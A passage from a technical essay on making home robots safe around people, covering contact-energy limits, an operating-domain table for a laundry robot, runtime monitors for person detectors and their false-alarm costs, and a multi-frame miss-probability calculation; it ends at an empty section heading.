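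The mower standard puts numbers on harmless contact. In automatic mode, a mower may transfer at most 5 joules to an obstacle. It may press with up to 260 newtons in the first half second and no more than 130 newtons after that. Since kinetic energy is E = ½mv², the highest speed that keeps a machine of mass m within an energy limit is

v = √(2E / m)

NEO weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), so it would have to stay below 0.58 metres per second to meet the mower's limit. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, at which the robot's kinetic energy is about 29 joules. With its maximum load of 25 kg, the energy at that speed rises to 54 joules, and the robot would have to stay below 0.43 metres per second to meet the limit. The mower limit doesn't apply to humanoids, and NEO's padded body spreads the force of a collision better than a hard casing, so the comparison shows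 only how far a light humanoid is from a machine that can safely bump into people.

1X also states that NEO has no points where a finger could get pinched and that its head injury criterion (HIC) is below 250. HIC is a crash-test measure that multiplies the duration of a blow to the head by the average acceleration raised to the power 2.5. The product page doesn't give the impact speed or head size used in the test, so a parent can't tell whether the figure applies to a toddler hit by a hand moving at its top speed of 8 metres per second. The pre-order terms describe all published specifications as general illustrations and not a warranty.

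### Where gentle contact is not enough

No speed limit makes contact with a mower's blade harmless, so the standard relies on an enclosure that keeps feet out. A tester pushes an artificial foot towards the blade from all around the machine, tilted by up to 15 degrees and with a force of up to 20 newtons. The foot must not reach the blade's path.

The original 2015 standard did not include a child's foot in this test. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018) added the foot of a standing child, and CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) added that of a kneeling child, which the tester uses with the mower running in automatic mode. Adding these two ordinary postures took five years and two amendments, even though the machine has only one task and one blade. The probes also represent only human feet, so a pass doesn't show whether the mower would injure a hedgehog.

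Another of its tests would suit home robots well. If a mower needs a contactless sensor to slow it down before impact and so meet the force limit, the sensor must respond to a cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high that matches its surroundings in colour and temperature. The cylinder is roughly a thin leg with no contrast or body heat. A learned person detector might well fail this test, because a cylinder isn't a person, but a robot that stops for any solid object would pass and would also stop for the person in the dark dressing gown.

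A humanoid that does housework has several hazards that low speed and soft padding leave in place.

- **Hot liquids.** A gentle nudge is enough to tip a cup of tea over a toddler. The heat does the damage, so limits on force are irrelevant.
- **Knives.** Ten newtons over 10 square centimetres of padded palm is a pressure of 10 kilopascals. The same force on a knife tip of 0.1 square millimetres is 100 megapascals, ten thousand times as much.
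- **Stairs.** A push that would be harmless in the living room can send a child down a flight of stairs. The NESS (2025) raises the opposite case, a 66-pound robot tumbling downstairs because a cat ran through its legs.
- **Falling.** If NEO's centre of mass is halfway up its 168 cm, toppling over releases about 250 joules, fifty times the mower's limit. Its full weight resting on a child would press with up to 290 newtons.

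Low mass reduces the danger from falls but doesn't eliminate it. In a press demonstration that smartmania.cz describes, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher under a human operator's control. Prather calls for robots to measure and manage their stability in real time, which may prevent some falls. A wheeled base with the battery mounted low would prevent more, but the robot could not climb stairs.

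The robot's task list can exclude work with hot liquids and knives, and a gate can keep the robot off the stairs. Harmless contact and a narrow domain therefore work best together, because each covers risks the other can't.

### A laundry robot's domain in ten lines

Suppose a maker wants to sell a robot that carries a hamper from the bathroom along a hall to the washing machine. Such products are close to market. Fox News says Isaac 1, Weave's mobile successor to the folding robot, can handle loaded hampers and put clothes away. The hypothetical robot here is simpler: it has four wheels, weighs 25 kg and works only when nobody is home.

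| Condition | What holds or checks it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody is moving about at home | Alarm set to "away", motion sensors, contacts on outside doors | Monitored |
| 2. Nobody is asleep or lying still in the three rooms | Nothing | Assumed |
| 3. Pets are shut out of the three rooms | Householder closes a door | Enforced, weakly |
| 4. The robot cannot reach the stairs | Stair gate with a contact | Enforced and monitored |
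| 5. Speed stays at or below 0.3 m/s | Gearing of the motors | Enforced |
| 6. The laundry weighs no more than 10 kg | Scale under the hamper | Monitored |
| 7. The hamper contains only cloth | Nothing | Assumed |
| 8. Nothing sticks up in front of the cameras | Light beam across the top of the hamper | Monitored |
| 9. The floor ahead is bright enough | Lamp and light sensor on the robot | Enforced and monitored |
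| 10. The robot stays upright without power | Four wheels, battery near the floor | Enforced |

Lines 5, 6 and 10 limit the harm when line 2 is false. Fully loaded, the robot weighs 35 kg and has 1.6 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, about a third of what the mower standard allows. If it bumps into a student asleep on the bathroom floor, it should stop without injuring him, provided a bumper also keeps the pushing force low. It could still injure his fingers, because each wheel presses down with about 86 newtons. The robot therefore needs a skirt close to the floor that pushes a hand aside before a wheel can climb onto it.

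Line 7 is harder to fix. A cat asleep in the hamper weighs perhaps 4 kg, which is within the limit, so the robot could carry it to the washing machine and load it with the clothes. The maker could leave loading to a person, which takes a minute or two per wash, or add a sensor that detects warmth among the clothes. Getting the robot to notice when any of these lines is no longer true is a separate problem.

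A person detector is much less necessary in this domain than it is for the kitchen arm. Fitting one would still be sensible, as a further check on line 2.

### Jae-Seong Lee's objection

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, doubts that this approach can work for humanoids. Asked in IEEE Spectrum's interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) why engineers can't simply define the robot's limits better, he answered that a domestic humanoid is valuable because it works in uncontrolled surroundings. Homes normally have elderly residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter, he said, and a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". Narrowing the domain until it resembles a factory's would therefore remove the reason to have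 the robot.

That value depends more on uncontrolled surroundings for some buyers than for others. Lee is thinking of older people, who he says are often the main intended users of care robots. Someone who needs a robot to fetch her glasses or steady her arm has to be in the room, so a robot limited to an empty home is worthless to her. The working couple mostly want the chores done, and a robot that does them at eleven in the morning is worth nearly as much to them as one that does them at six in the evening. Robot vacuums and Isaac 0 also suggest that people will buy a machine for one job, although neither is a humanoid.

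Homes differ both in their rooms and objects and in who is present. The claim that a tighter domain removes this value does not separate these two kinds of variety. The laundry robot's domain severely restricts who is present, but the robot must still handle any hamper, hall or pile of clothes. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, has shown that a robot can make some progress with varied rooms and objects. In September 2026 it reported trials in 30 homes that its robot had never seen, in which the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without the company's pretraining on human behaviour.

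Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that those figures are the company's own and have not been peer-reviewed. They measure only whether the robot made the bed, and a robot could make every bed and still fail to detect a child. The trials therefore support the claim that a robot can cope with unfamiliar rooms, but provide no evidence that it is safe around the people who live in them.

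Even if Lee is right about both points, a tighter domain could still be a solution. He concludes only that such robots would be "less useful", and a less useful robot may still be worth buying. Makers accept some loss of usefulness whenever they limit a robot's speed. Lee's argument does hold against a company that wants to advertise a general helper for the whole family while defending its safety with a domain that excludes most of the family.

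Elsewhere in the interview, Lee makes the stronger point that the robot changes what people do, and people change what the robot perceives and does next. A child who discovers that the robot freezes whenever she jumps in front of it will make a game of it. Parents who have watched it stop many times may begin to leave her alone with it. The robot's presence can therefore make a domain wrong, even if the domain perfectly described how people behaved before the robot arrived.

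He also complains that the revised ISO 13482 lacks binding criteria and test methods for such hazards. A companion ISO document does provide test methods for the standard's requirements, but the manufacturer decides from its own risk assessment which tests and parameters apply. The manufacturer therefore largely decides whose behaviour counts as normal, which is close to Lee's concern.

### Starting narrow and widening later

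The usual reply to an objection like Lee's is that a maker can start with a small domain and extend it as evidence comes in. Weave's products follow this order, with a fixed folding robot before a mobile one. But coverage of the two robots doesn't show that Weave used safety evidence to decide when to move from one to the other, and commercial reasons would produce the same order.

Testing in a narrow domain produces evidence only about that domain. Ten thousand hours in empty homes can show that the laundry robot stays off the stairs and keeps its balance, but not how often it fails to detect an approaching child, because no children were present. If the maker then allows people in because "nothing has happened", it is relying on evidence that does not apply to the new condition.

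To get around this, the maker can leave the detector running with the motors off after the family comes home. The parked robot records what it would have reported, and the maker compares this with what fixed sensors or human reviewers find. This gives a miss rate for real children in real homes without putting them at risk. It also requires hours of footage of those children, so the maker would need the family's consent and should preferably process the footage inside the home.

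A parked robot still sees too little, because it views the room from one spot and children have no reason yet to play with it. The maker would then have to test the robot moving slowly near adults who know it, then near older children with a parent beside them, and only much later near infants. The maker needs to set a pass mark for each step in advance, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

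Outsiders could help check whether a maker is ready for each step. KQED reports that a proposed county resolution in California would require permits for humanoids and use the data to evaluate fires and other safety issues. Permit data would show where robots are working, but the county would also need reports of near misses to judge a maker's readiness. Some steps should be reversible. If children come closer to the moving robot than they did to the parked one, the maker has to go back to running it in an empty home until the detector or the speed limit has changed.

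## Detecting that the robot has left its domain, and reacting

A maker can send a robot back to working in an empty home only if the maker finds out that children are coming too close. This requires a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the robot is still within its operating domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats domain exits as inevitable in open surroundings, even though developers should try to prevent them. Its safety argument requires the vehicle to read each condition correctly, conclude from the readings that it has left its domain, and then carry out a manoeuvre that reduces the risk as far as possible.

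The measurement, the limit and the reaction can each fail separately. A kitchen robot could measure the brightness wrongly, compare a correct reading with a limit meant for a different camera, or raise the right alarm but keep moving because the alarm isn't connected to the motors.

### Checking named conditions

The simplest monitor measures one condition and compares it with a limit. Because the rule is explicit, an engineer can verify it with ordinary tests. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main advantage of checking the domain directly.

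**Light.** Software can measure brightness from the camera image. For drone detection, Belcaid and colleagues averaged the pixels' "value", the brightness component of a common colour code. An average over the whole image can hide a dark corner, so a robot should calculate it separately for each part of the picture, especially the floor from which people approach. In a factory, this detects a failed lamp. In a home, it also detects dusk, but not a person in dark clothes in front of dark cupboards, because the picture as a whole is bright enough.

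To detect a blocked lens in a factory, a technician can stick a few high-contrast markers in view of each ceiling camera. If a marker disappears from the picture, something is blocking the view and could also be hiding a person. A mobile home robot has no fixed view, but it can hold its gripper in front of the camera at start-up and check that the image is sharp. This check detects a tea towel over the camera but may miss a greasy smear at the edge of the lens.

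The robot can compare its surroundings with a stored map to detect that somebody has carried it upstairs or pushed it aside while it was off, but this comparison doesn't show who else is in the room.

**Gates and doors.** A gate switch reports an opening immediately, but a switch that somebody has taped down always reports "closed". Software can look for this by comparing the switch with the maintenance log. If the log records a tool change inside the cell on a day when the switch stayed closed, somebody has probably bypassed it. A home has no maintenance log, but the family opens the kitchen door every day, so a contact on that door that hasn't changed for two days needs checking.

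A sensor can also give a wrong reading that looks normal. In an aviation example from Kaakai and colleagues, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, which is within the permitted range, so altitude limits can't catch the error. They suggest cross-checking different kinds of input. A kitchen robot could compare its light sensor's reading with its camera's automatic exposure time, since a camera needs only a short exposure in a bright room.

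Direct checks rarely cover the whole domain. For a system that finds the runway during landing, Dario and colleagues use a domain with four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is in the approach zone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the weather is clear and light. Their monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the data contain nothing about weather or lighting, and software can't confirm that the runway is fully visible without finding it first. Similarly, a robot in a home can't confirm that furniture does not hide people without finding the people first.

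The checks themselves can miss things. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking how often a vehicle in service fails to recognise snowfall. A home robot's maker could do the same for its glare check, using pictures from customers who agree to share them.

### Counting people in and out

In a factory with a badge door, software can compare the number of people who have badged in with the number the cameras find. If five have badged in and the cameras find six, somebody has followed a colleague through the door. If the cameras find only four, one person may have left without badging out, or may be lying undetected behind a machine. The count is unusually useful because few direct checks give any sign that the detector has missed someone. When the numbers differ, the arm should run at reduced speed until they match or a supervisor has looked.

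Two errors can cancel out. If a visitor follows someone in while a worker is hidden from every camera, the numbers match and the software raises no alarm.

The method transfers badly to homes. A count based on phones omits toddlers, and a sensor at the front door may count a mother carrying a baby as one person. The robot's cameras also cover only one room, so it will normally find only some of the family, such as two of four members. Counting could work for a single closed room with a sensor at every door, but few families would want to install those sensors.

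### Measuring how unusual a picture is

Direct checks cover only conditions that someone listed in advance. Novelty detection instead measures how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. It can compare simple properties such as brightness, or the detector's internal features, which are intermediate numbers the detector calculates.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

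Here x is the list of feature values for the new picture, and μ is the list of their averages over the training pictures. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. A large D means the new picture is far from the average, relative to how much the training pictures usually vary.

Suppose the features are brightness and the number of visible edges, and that bright pictures usually show more edges (a correlation of 0.9). A picture that is two standard deviations above average in both features scores 2.1. A picture that is two standard deviations above average in brightness but two below in edges scores 8.9. A sunlit kitchen full of steam might look like that. Separate limits on brightness and edges, each set equally far above and below the average, would treat the two pictures alike.

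An engineer sets the threshold by scoring normal pictures that were not in the training data and picking a value that, for example, 95% of them stay below. The engineer accepts the other 5% as false alarms. That rate applies only to pictures like the ones the engineer used, so it could be much higher in a new customer's kitchen.

Dario and colleagues tested a simpler version with separate limits for brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). They degraded 2,212 runway images in several ways and recorded how many of the detector's faulty results the monitor caught.

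| Degradation | Images with a detector error | Share of those the monitor rejected | Good results wrongly rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness, mild | 28.1% | 85% | 57.2% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 37% | 31.1% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 16% | 13.4% |
| Out of focus, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 57.9% |

The monitor got its perfect score on out-of-focus images by rejecting every image, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The frosted blur is probably the closest to a steamed-up lens, and the monitor let through most of the errors on those images, so a home robot would need a separate check for condensation.

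The runway detector made an error on 20.2% of the undegraded images. The team combined the novelty monitor with its position check and a monitor of the detector's internal values. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the faulty results, but they also rejected good results on 31.1% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the faulty results, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. About 38% of the images that the monitor of internal values rejected contained an error, compared with about 22% for each of the other two.

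The position check and the novelty monitor, however, were designed to flag images to which the safety claim doesn't apply, not to predict errors, and a detector can handle some of those images well. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe", although a system can cope with an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one.

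### Predicting a missed person

A developer can also train a monitor on the detector's actual misses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a widely used detector, YOLOv8, with 64,115 everyday photographs of people. One part of their monitor condenses the detector's internal values into a list of 64 numbers, *a*. Another part condenses the output of DINO, a general image model, into a second list, *b*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

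s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Training moves the two lists closer together for photographs in which the detector found everyone and further apart for those in which it missed somebody. The monitor rejects a photograph if s is below 0.843. The team chose this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone.

Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. When three ordinary novelty scores, set to the same false-alarm rate, were used instead, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than when photographs were rejected at random. That is understandable, because a photograph of somebody half hidden behind a table isn't unusual. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, since only the monitor learned from examples of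 misses.

The monitor helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of picture. Across six collections that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector found 34.2% of the people in accepted pictures, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for such pictures too, but its results contradict this. For the bad-weather photographs, which are the most relevant to a robot, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the accepted photographs.

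How a developer defines failure during training also matters. *LFA* (2026), a study of monitors for automated driving, notes that earlier monitors learned to predict an average accuracy for the whole picture, which can hide a single missed object. It labels a picture as a failure if the detector missed anything, as Zimmermann and colleagues do for people. Both studies also count a person as missed when the detector's box overlaps her true outline too little. This rule is stricter than the kitchen arm needs if the arm stops for a person anywhere in the picture.

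### A person without a box

Many monitors for object detectors score each bounding box. Dario and colleagues' monitor, for example, stores the detector's internal values for correct detections and flags a new box whose values fall outside the stored ranges. If the detector draws no box around the child under the table, such a monitor cannot flag the miss, because it has no box to score.

The runway team could work around this because each of its test images contained exactly one runway, so a result with no box had to be wrong. A kitchen often has no one in it, which means a result with no box is usually correct and can't serve as an alarm.

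*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) presents a method that checks whether the objects a detector has predicted are unfamiliar. It takes an average of 0.1 seconds per picture, compared with 0.48 seconds for the fastest version of a rival method. The average includes only pictures with at least one predicted object and excludes the detector's own running time. At 10 pictures a second, the check would use the whole interval between two pictures. The timing also comes from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that is impractical for a kitchen robot. Because the method checks only predicted objects, it could not flag the child under the table if the detector missed the child.

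Monitors that look at the whole picture can at least raise an alarm in such a case. *TRIM* (2026) describes a missed person as a silent failure, because the rest of the system receives no sign of it. The study examines whether changes in a laser-based detector's internal values over several frames indicate that the detector is missing something or is about to. Such a monitor often can't locate the missed person, so the arm has to react as if she could be anywhere within its reach.

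Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by storing a person's last known position. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, nine misses would last 0.9 seconds, enough time for a person walking at 1,600 mm/s to cover 1.4 metres. Tracking also works only for people the detector has already found.

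### Motion detection as a second channel

A designer can add a second way of finding people instead of monitoring the detector. If the two methods disagree, at least one is wrong, and the robot can stop without working out which.

Kurzidem and colleagues use conventional motion detection as a fallback. It runs alongside the learned detector on the camera images, with depth images added to make it more stable, and doesn't need to be trained to recognize people. They intend it to catch people the detector misses, such as a worker who bends down to tie her shoe but still moves her hands and shoulders. They report no test of the fallback, so it is unknown how many of the detector's misses it would catch.

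The arm and the driverless trucks in the hall also move, and the software has to ignore both, or the arm would never run. The software can calculate the arm's position from its joint angles, and the learned detector draws boxes around the trucks. But a worker walking close behind a truck may be inside the area that the software ignores.

Checking for motion is also harder on a mobile home robot than with the hall's fixed ceiling cameras, because everything in the robot's picture shifts as it drives. The software must either subtract the robot's own movement, which it can do only approximately, or check for motion only while the robot is standing still.

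The fallback motion detector misses people who aren't moving. If a worker faints beside the arm, the learned detector may miss her too, because she is lying down. Both detectors could also miss a child keeping still in a game of hide-and-seek.

One remedy is for the software to mark the area as occupied when something enters and clear the mark only when something leaves. This suits a factory arm, because everyone who reaches it has to cross the edge of the monitored area. A home robot, however, may drive into a room where someone is already asleep on the carpet, so there was no entrance to record. The robot could instead compare the room with a stored depth map of the empty room and treat any new solid object as a person. This would detect the sleeping person, but the robot would also stop for harmless objects such as a shopping bag.

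The two channels in the factory also share the same cameras, so smoke or a covered lens can disable both at once. A pressure mat or radar sensor would be more independent of the cameras. Mint reports that the American company Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources, and that devices mounted in the workspace can help control a humanoid. Such devices suit a factory better than a home, where every room would need its own set.

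### Changes over days and weeks

Some domain exits happen too slowly for any of these checks to detect. Hodge and colleagues give the example of plants growing around a farm robot, which they contrast with a lighting failure in a warehouse that a robot must notice at once.

In a home, dust can gradually build up on the camera lens. If it reduces the sharpness of the picture by 0.5% a day, the picture loses 26% of its sharpness in two months, although the change from one day to the next is too small to see. A monitor that compares today's picture with last week's would find a loss of only 3.4%, so the monitor needs a fixed reference from the day of installation.

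Hodge and colleagues describe control charts, a method from factory quality control, as one way to find such changes. The maker records a quantity every day for the first few weeks and calculates its average and standard deviation. Later, a daily value more than three standard deviations from that average raises an alarm. If the values follow a normal distribution and the days are independent, each quantity produces a false alarm about once every 370 days. With ten quantities, there is a false alarm about once every 37 days.

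In a factory, the chart could track picture sharpness, the speed of people near the arm and the number of stops per shift. A new truck route or a change of workwear might show up there before anyone tells the detector team. In a home, the chart could also track the height of moving objects. If something less than 50 centimetres high starts crossing the living room and the family has a baby but no dog, the baby has probably started to crawl. The home chart is harder to read because it also changes with the seasons, as evenings get darker and windows stay shut, even when there is no fault.

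A slow change seldom calls for an emergency stop. The maker should arrange an inspection and decide whether the domain still describes the home. According to Hodge and colleagues, a lasting change may require retraining both the detector and its monitor, and updating the domain and the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe).

### Recognising children in order to exclude them

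If a domain includes the condition "no children present", the robot needs a component that recognises children to monitor it. If the maker had a component that did this reliably, the robot could use it to protect children, and the domain wouldn't need to exclude them. Without one, the robot can't detect when the condition has failed.

The children whom the detector misses are also the hardest for the monitor to recognise. A child under a blanket, or behind a chair with only one arm showing, is hard for both. Suppose a detector misses 6% of children and the monitor's separate child recogniser misses 25%, which is roughly the result of the best tool in the test by Kireev and colleagues. If the two fail independently, together they miss 1.5% of children. If the recogniser fails on every child whom the detector misses, together they still miss 6%, and the monitor catches none of the children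 the detector missed.

Novelty detection doesn't solve cases that look much like the training data but differ in meaning, which Hodge and colleagues describe as an open problem. For example, a small child beside a sofa probably changes the picture no more than an adult sitting on the floor does.

A learned monitor also needs its own evidence that it works. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves learned novelty detectors out of its method because each would need separate training and assurance, including its own operating domain, which the maker would then have to monitor too. This chain of monitors ends only when a condition is checked by a sensor that does not have to recognise anything, such as a door contact or a light sensor.

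Some conditions avoid this circularity. A light sensor can detect that the room is dark without finding a person, and a depth sensor can measure how fast something approaches without identifying it. A simple measurement can sometimes replace recognition. For example, a robot might treat any moving thing shorter than 120 centimetres as a child. It would also react to a dog or a kneeling adult, which is harmless, but it would miss a child standing on a chair.

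### Treating every unidentified moving thing as a person

The best response to the circularity problem is for the robot to treat every moving thing as a person unless it has identified it as something else, and to assume a fast-moving child when calculating stopping distance. The robot then doesn't have to recognise a child in a costume, because it only has to detect that something is moving and that it can't identify it.

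Detecting that the robot has left its domain is easy in a factory, because almost everything that moves near the arm is either a worker or a truck, and a truck can report its position by radio. The software can check that report against the camera images before the arm ignores the truck.

In a home, the arm loses time to this rule mainly because of pets. If a cat crosses forty times a day and each crossing stops the arm for 30 seconds, the arm loses 20 minutes a day. That may be acceptable, but if somebody has to press a button after each stop, the arm is useless while the family is out and annoying while they are home.

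Exempting the cat brings back the risk of mistaking an infant for an animal. A safer compromise is for the arm to slow to a speed at which contact does no harm when it identifies the cat, and to stop for anything it can't identify. If it mistakes an infant for the cat, the slow speed protects her only if the arm isn't holding a knife or a hot pan.

The rule also doesn't help a person who is lying still. To protect her, the robot has to treat unknown solid objects as people too, so it will stop for things like a shopping bag. Householders may tolerate these stops if the robot shows them a picture of the object and asks them to move it.

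### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If one frame in 10,000 causes a false alarm and the frames are independent, that produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. At the 5% rate that Zimmermann and colleagues use, there would be 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds. That is too many for their monitor to control a robot's brakes at that setting, though it may be useful for finding training pictures in which the detector has missed somebody.

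A robot that works two hours a day would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 500,000 frames to limit false alarms to one a week.

Successive frames aren't independent. A coat on a chair may trigger the monitor in every frame until somebody moves it. The household then has one long interruption instead of many short ones, and restarting the robot doesn't help. The maker should therefore report how many interruptions occur per hour and how long they last.

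An engineer can reduce random false alarms by requiring two suspicious frames in a row. If frames are independent, this cuts 3.6 false alarms an hour to about one every 2,800 hours. It also delays the alarm by 0.1 seconds, in which a child running at 3,000 mm/s covers 30 centimetres. The second frame doesn't help with the coat on the chair. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running their monitor only on every few frames because it needs a second large model. Running it on every fifth frame could delay an alarm by half a second, in which the same child would cover 1.5 metres.

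False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. Suppose the robot works two hours a day and leaves its domain once a day. With 3.6 false alarms an hour, about one alarm in eight is real. The family learns that pressing "continue" is usually right, so they will also press it when the alarm is real, even if a child is behind the sofa.

Loosening the threshold reduces interruptions but lets more domain exits pass unnoticed. The added risk per hour depends on how often the robot leaves its domain. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Monitoring runway images is easier in one respect than monitoring a home robot's, because a landing lasts only minutes while the robot may work for hours every day.

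### Slow, stop, retreat or ask

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the robot must react. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors for automated vehicles that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe. It argues that a choice between "running" and "off" is too crude. It also cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of an emergency manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect how safe the outcome is.

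**Slowing down** suits conditions that worsen gradually, such as fading daylight. A kitchen robot could slow down at one brightness and stop at a lower one. It should speed up again only when the room is clearly brighter than the first limit, or it will switch back and forth between speeds whenever a cloud passes. If the robot can no longer rely on its detector, it has to move slowly enough to bump into somebody without injuring them.

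Stopping is usually the best reaction for an arm bolted to a worktop. This can still cause harm if the arm has trapped somebody against a cupboard, so a person must be able to push the arm away when its power is off. A mobile robot can also stop in a bad place, such as a doorway the family needs to escape a fire.

**Retreating** solves that problem but requires the robot to move when it has the least information about its surroundings. It should go back slowly, only along the path it has just taken, and only if a sensor covers that path, because a toddler may have followed the robot.

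**Asking** a person for help is useful because they may understand what the software can't. Hodge and colleagues list asking a human operator as one possible response to an alarm, along with a fallback with reduced performance. A factory supervisor can walk over and look, but a person who lives in the home may be at work with her phone on silent, so the robot there has to be in a safe state before it asks and stay in it if nobody replies.

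The table gives one possible set of reactions for a kitchen robot on wheels.

| Alarm | Reaction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The room is getting dark | Turn on the lamp and slow down | Brightness well above the limit |
| Something covers the lens | Stop | An adult clears the lens and the start-up check passes |
| The kitchen door opens in a domain that requires an empty room | Stop | An adult checks the room and closes the door |
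| Something unidentified moves nearby | Stop | The sensors follow it out of the room |
| The robot has lost its position | Stop | An adult confirms where it is |
| The picture has changed over several weeks | Work only when nobody is home | The maker inspects and retests |

### Who may restart the robot

The robot can clear some of these alarms itself, but others should require a person. After an alarm for poor light, an automatic restart is reasonable once a sensor measures that the light is sufficient again. After an alarm for a child, an automatic restart is dangerous even if she has disappeared from the picture, because she may have crawled under the table. The exception is when the sensors have tracked her out through the door.

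A factory can choose and train the people who may restart the arm. It can also put the restart button outside the cell, in a place with a view of the whole cell, so that whoever presses it can first check that no colleagues are inside. A separate command should start the movement, so that pressing the button by accident doesn't move the arm.

A home has no such person. A three-year-old will press a glowing button on a robot, so the restart control needs a code or has to be out of a child's reach. If the code is entered in an app, a parent can restart the robot from the office without seeing the kitchen. The app could show a live picture first, but that picture comes from the same cameras that have just lost track of the child. For alarms about people, the maker should require an adult to be in the room for a restart, even though the robot will then sometimes stand idle all day.

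The maker can also limit repeated restarts. For example, after three alarms of the same kind in an hour, the robot could stay off until somebody has dealt with the cause. The maker could use the restart log to find which alarms people dismiss within a second or two, apparently without looking.

### Cutting power to a balancing robot

An emergency stop usually ends with the power off. That is safe for a four-wheeled robot on a level floor, but a two-legged humanoid without power can fall on somebody. A rigid rod as tall as 1X's NEO (168 cm), starting at rest with a lean of five degrees, reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. A humanoid would fall differently because its legs would fold, but an infant on the floor beside it couldn't crawl away in that time.

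A balancing robot has to stop in two stages. It first stops walking and lowers itself under power, for example by kneeling, and only then switches off. This works well after a domain exit, such as entering a dark room or encountering an unexpected visitor, because the motors and balance sensors still function. The robot needs clear floor to kneel on, however, and the person who triggered the stop may be standing or lying there. It may be safer for the robot to stand still with its power on until that person has moved.

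The two-stage stop is less reliable when the robot itself is faulty, because it depends on parts that may have failed. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged humanoid that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). The company's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. That should reduce the area in which it can hit somebody, but it would still land on anyone at its feet.

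The emergency button on a robot that can fall when it loses power needs careful design. In a factory, workers can learn to stand back before pressing it, and a fence may keep them away from the robot. In a home, the person most likely to reach for the button is a parent whose child is already next to the robot. If the button cuts the power at once, the robot could fall on the child.

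## Calculating whether the safety claim holds in each place

Detectors miss some people and monitors don't recognise every domain exit, so a maker has to calculate whether the remaining misses are rare enough. Kurzidem and colleagues published such a calculation for their factory arm. Its seemingly reassuring result depends on assumptions that are doubtful in a factory and more doubtful in a home.

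### Nine frames in a row

The team marked 7,532 people in 2,520 frames and tested its detector on them. The detector missed 1,897, a miss rate of about 0.25. The team deliberately chose difficult examples, including people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the everyday miss rate in the hall is probably lower. The frames show about three people each, and the arm stops if the detector finds anyone near it. A worker whom the detector misses can therefore still be protected if it finds a colleague near the arm, but a worker alone there has no such protection.

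The target was PL b, which means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A miss rate of 0.25 is far too high for that, so the team proposes combining consecutive frames. The system then overlooks a person only if the detector misses her in all of them. If the frames are independent, the chance of this is the single-frame miss rate multiplied by itself once for each frame:

0.2518⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

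0.2518⁹ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁶

Nine is the smallest number of frames that gives a result below 10⁻⁵. The team concludes that nine frames satisfy the requirement, provided they are statistically independent.

This works only if one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the arm. An engineer who wants fewer false alarms might require two. The system would then also miss anyone detected only once, which raises the chance of missing a person to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 28 times as high. Bringing it back below 10⁻⁵ would take eleven frames.

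### A probability is not an hourly rate

The nine-frame result is a probability per approach, while the PL b limit is a rate per hour, so the two can be compared directly only at one demand an hour. At ten demands an hour, nine frames give 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ missed demands an hour, which is in the PL a band. Ten frames fall just short of PL b, so the arm needs eleven.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) converts a failure limit per flight into a limit per sign for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety analysis allows the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight from missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A robot maker can do the same division after counting how often people approach the robot. In a factory, the camera method of Bajrami and colleagues could probably provide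 that count.

### Frames that fail together

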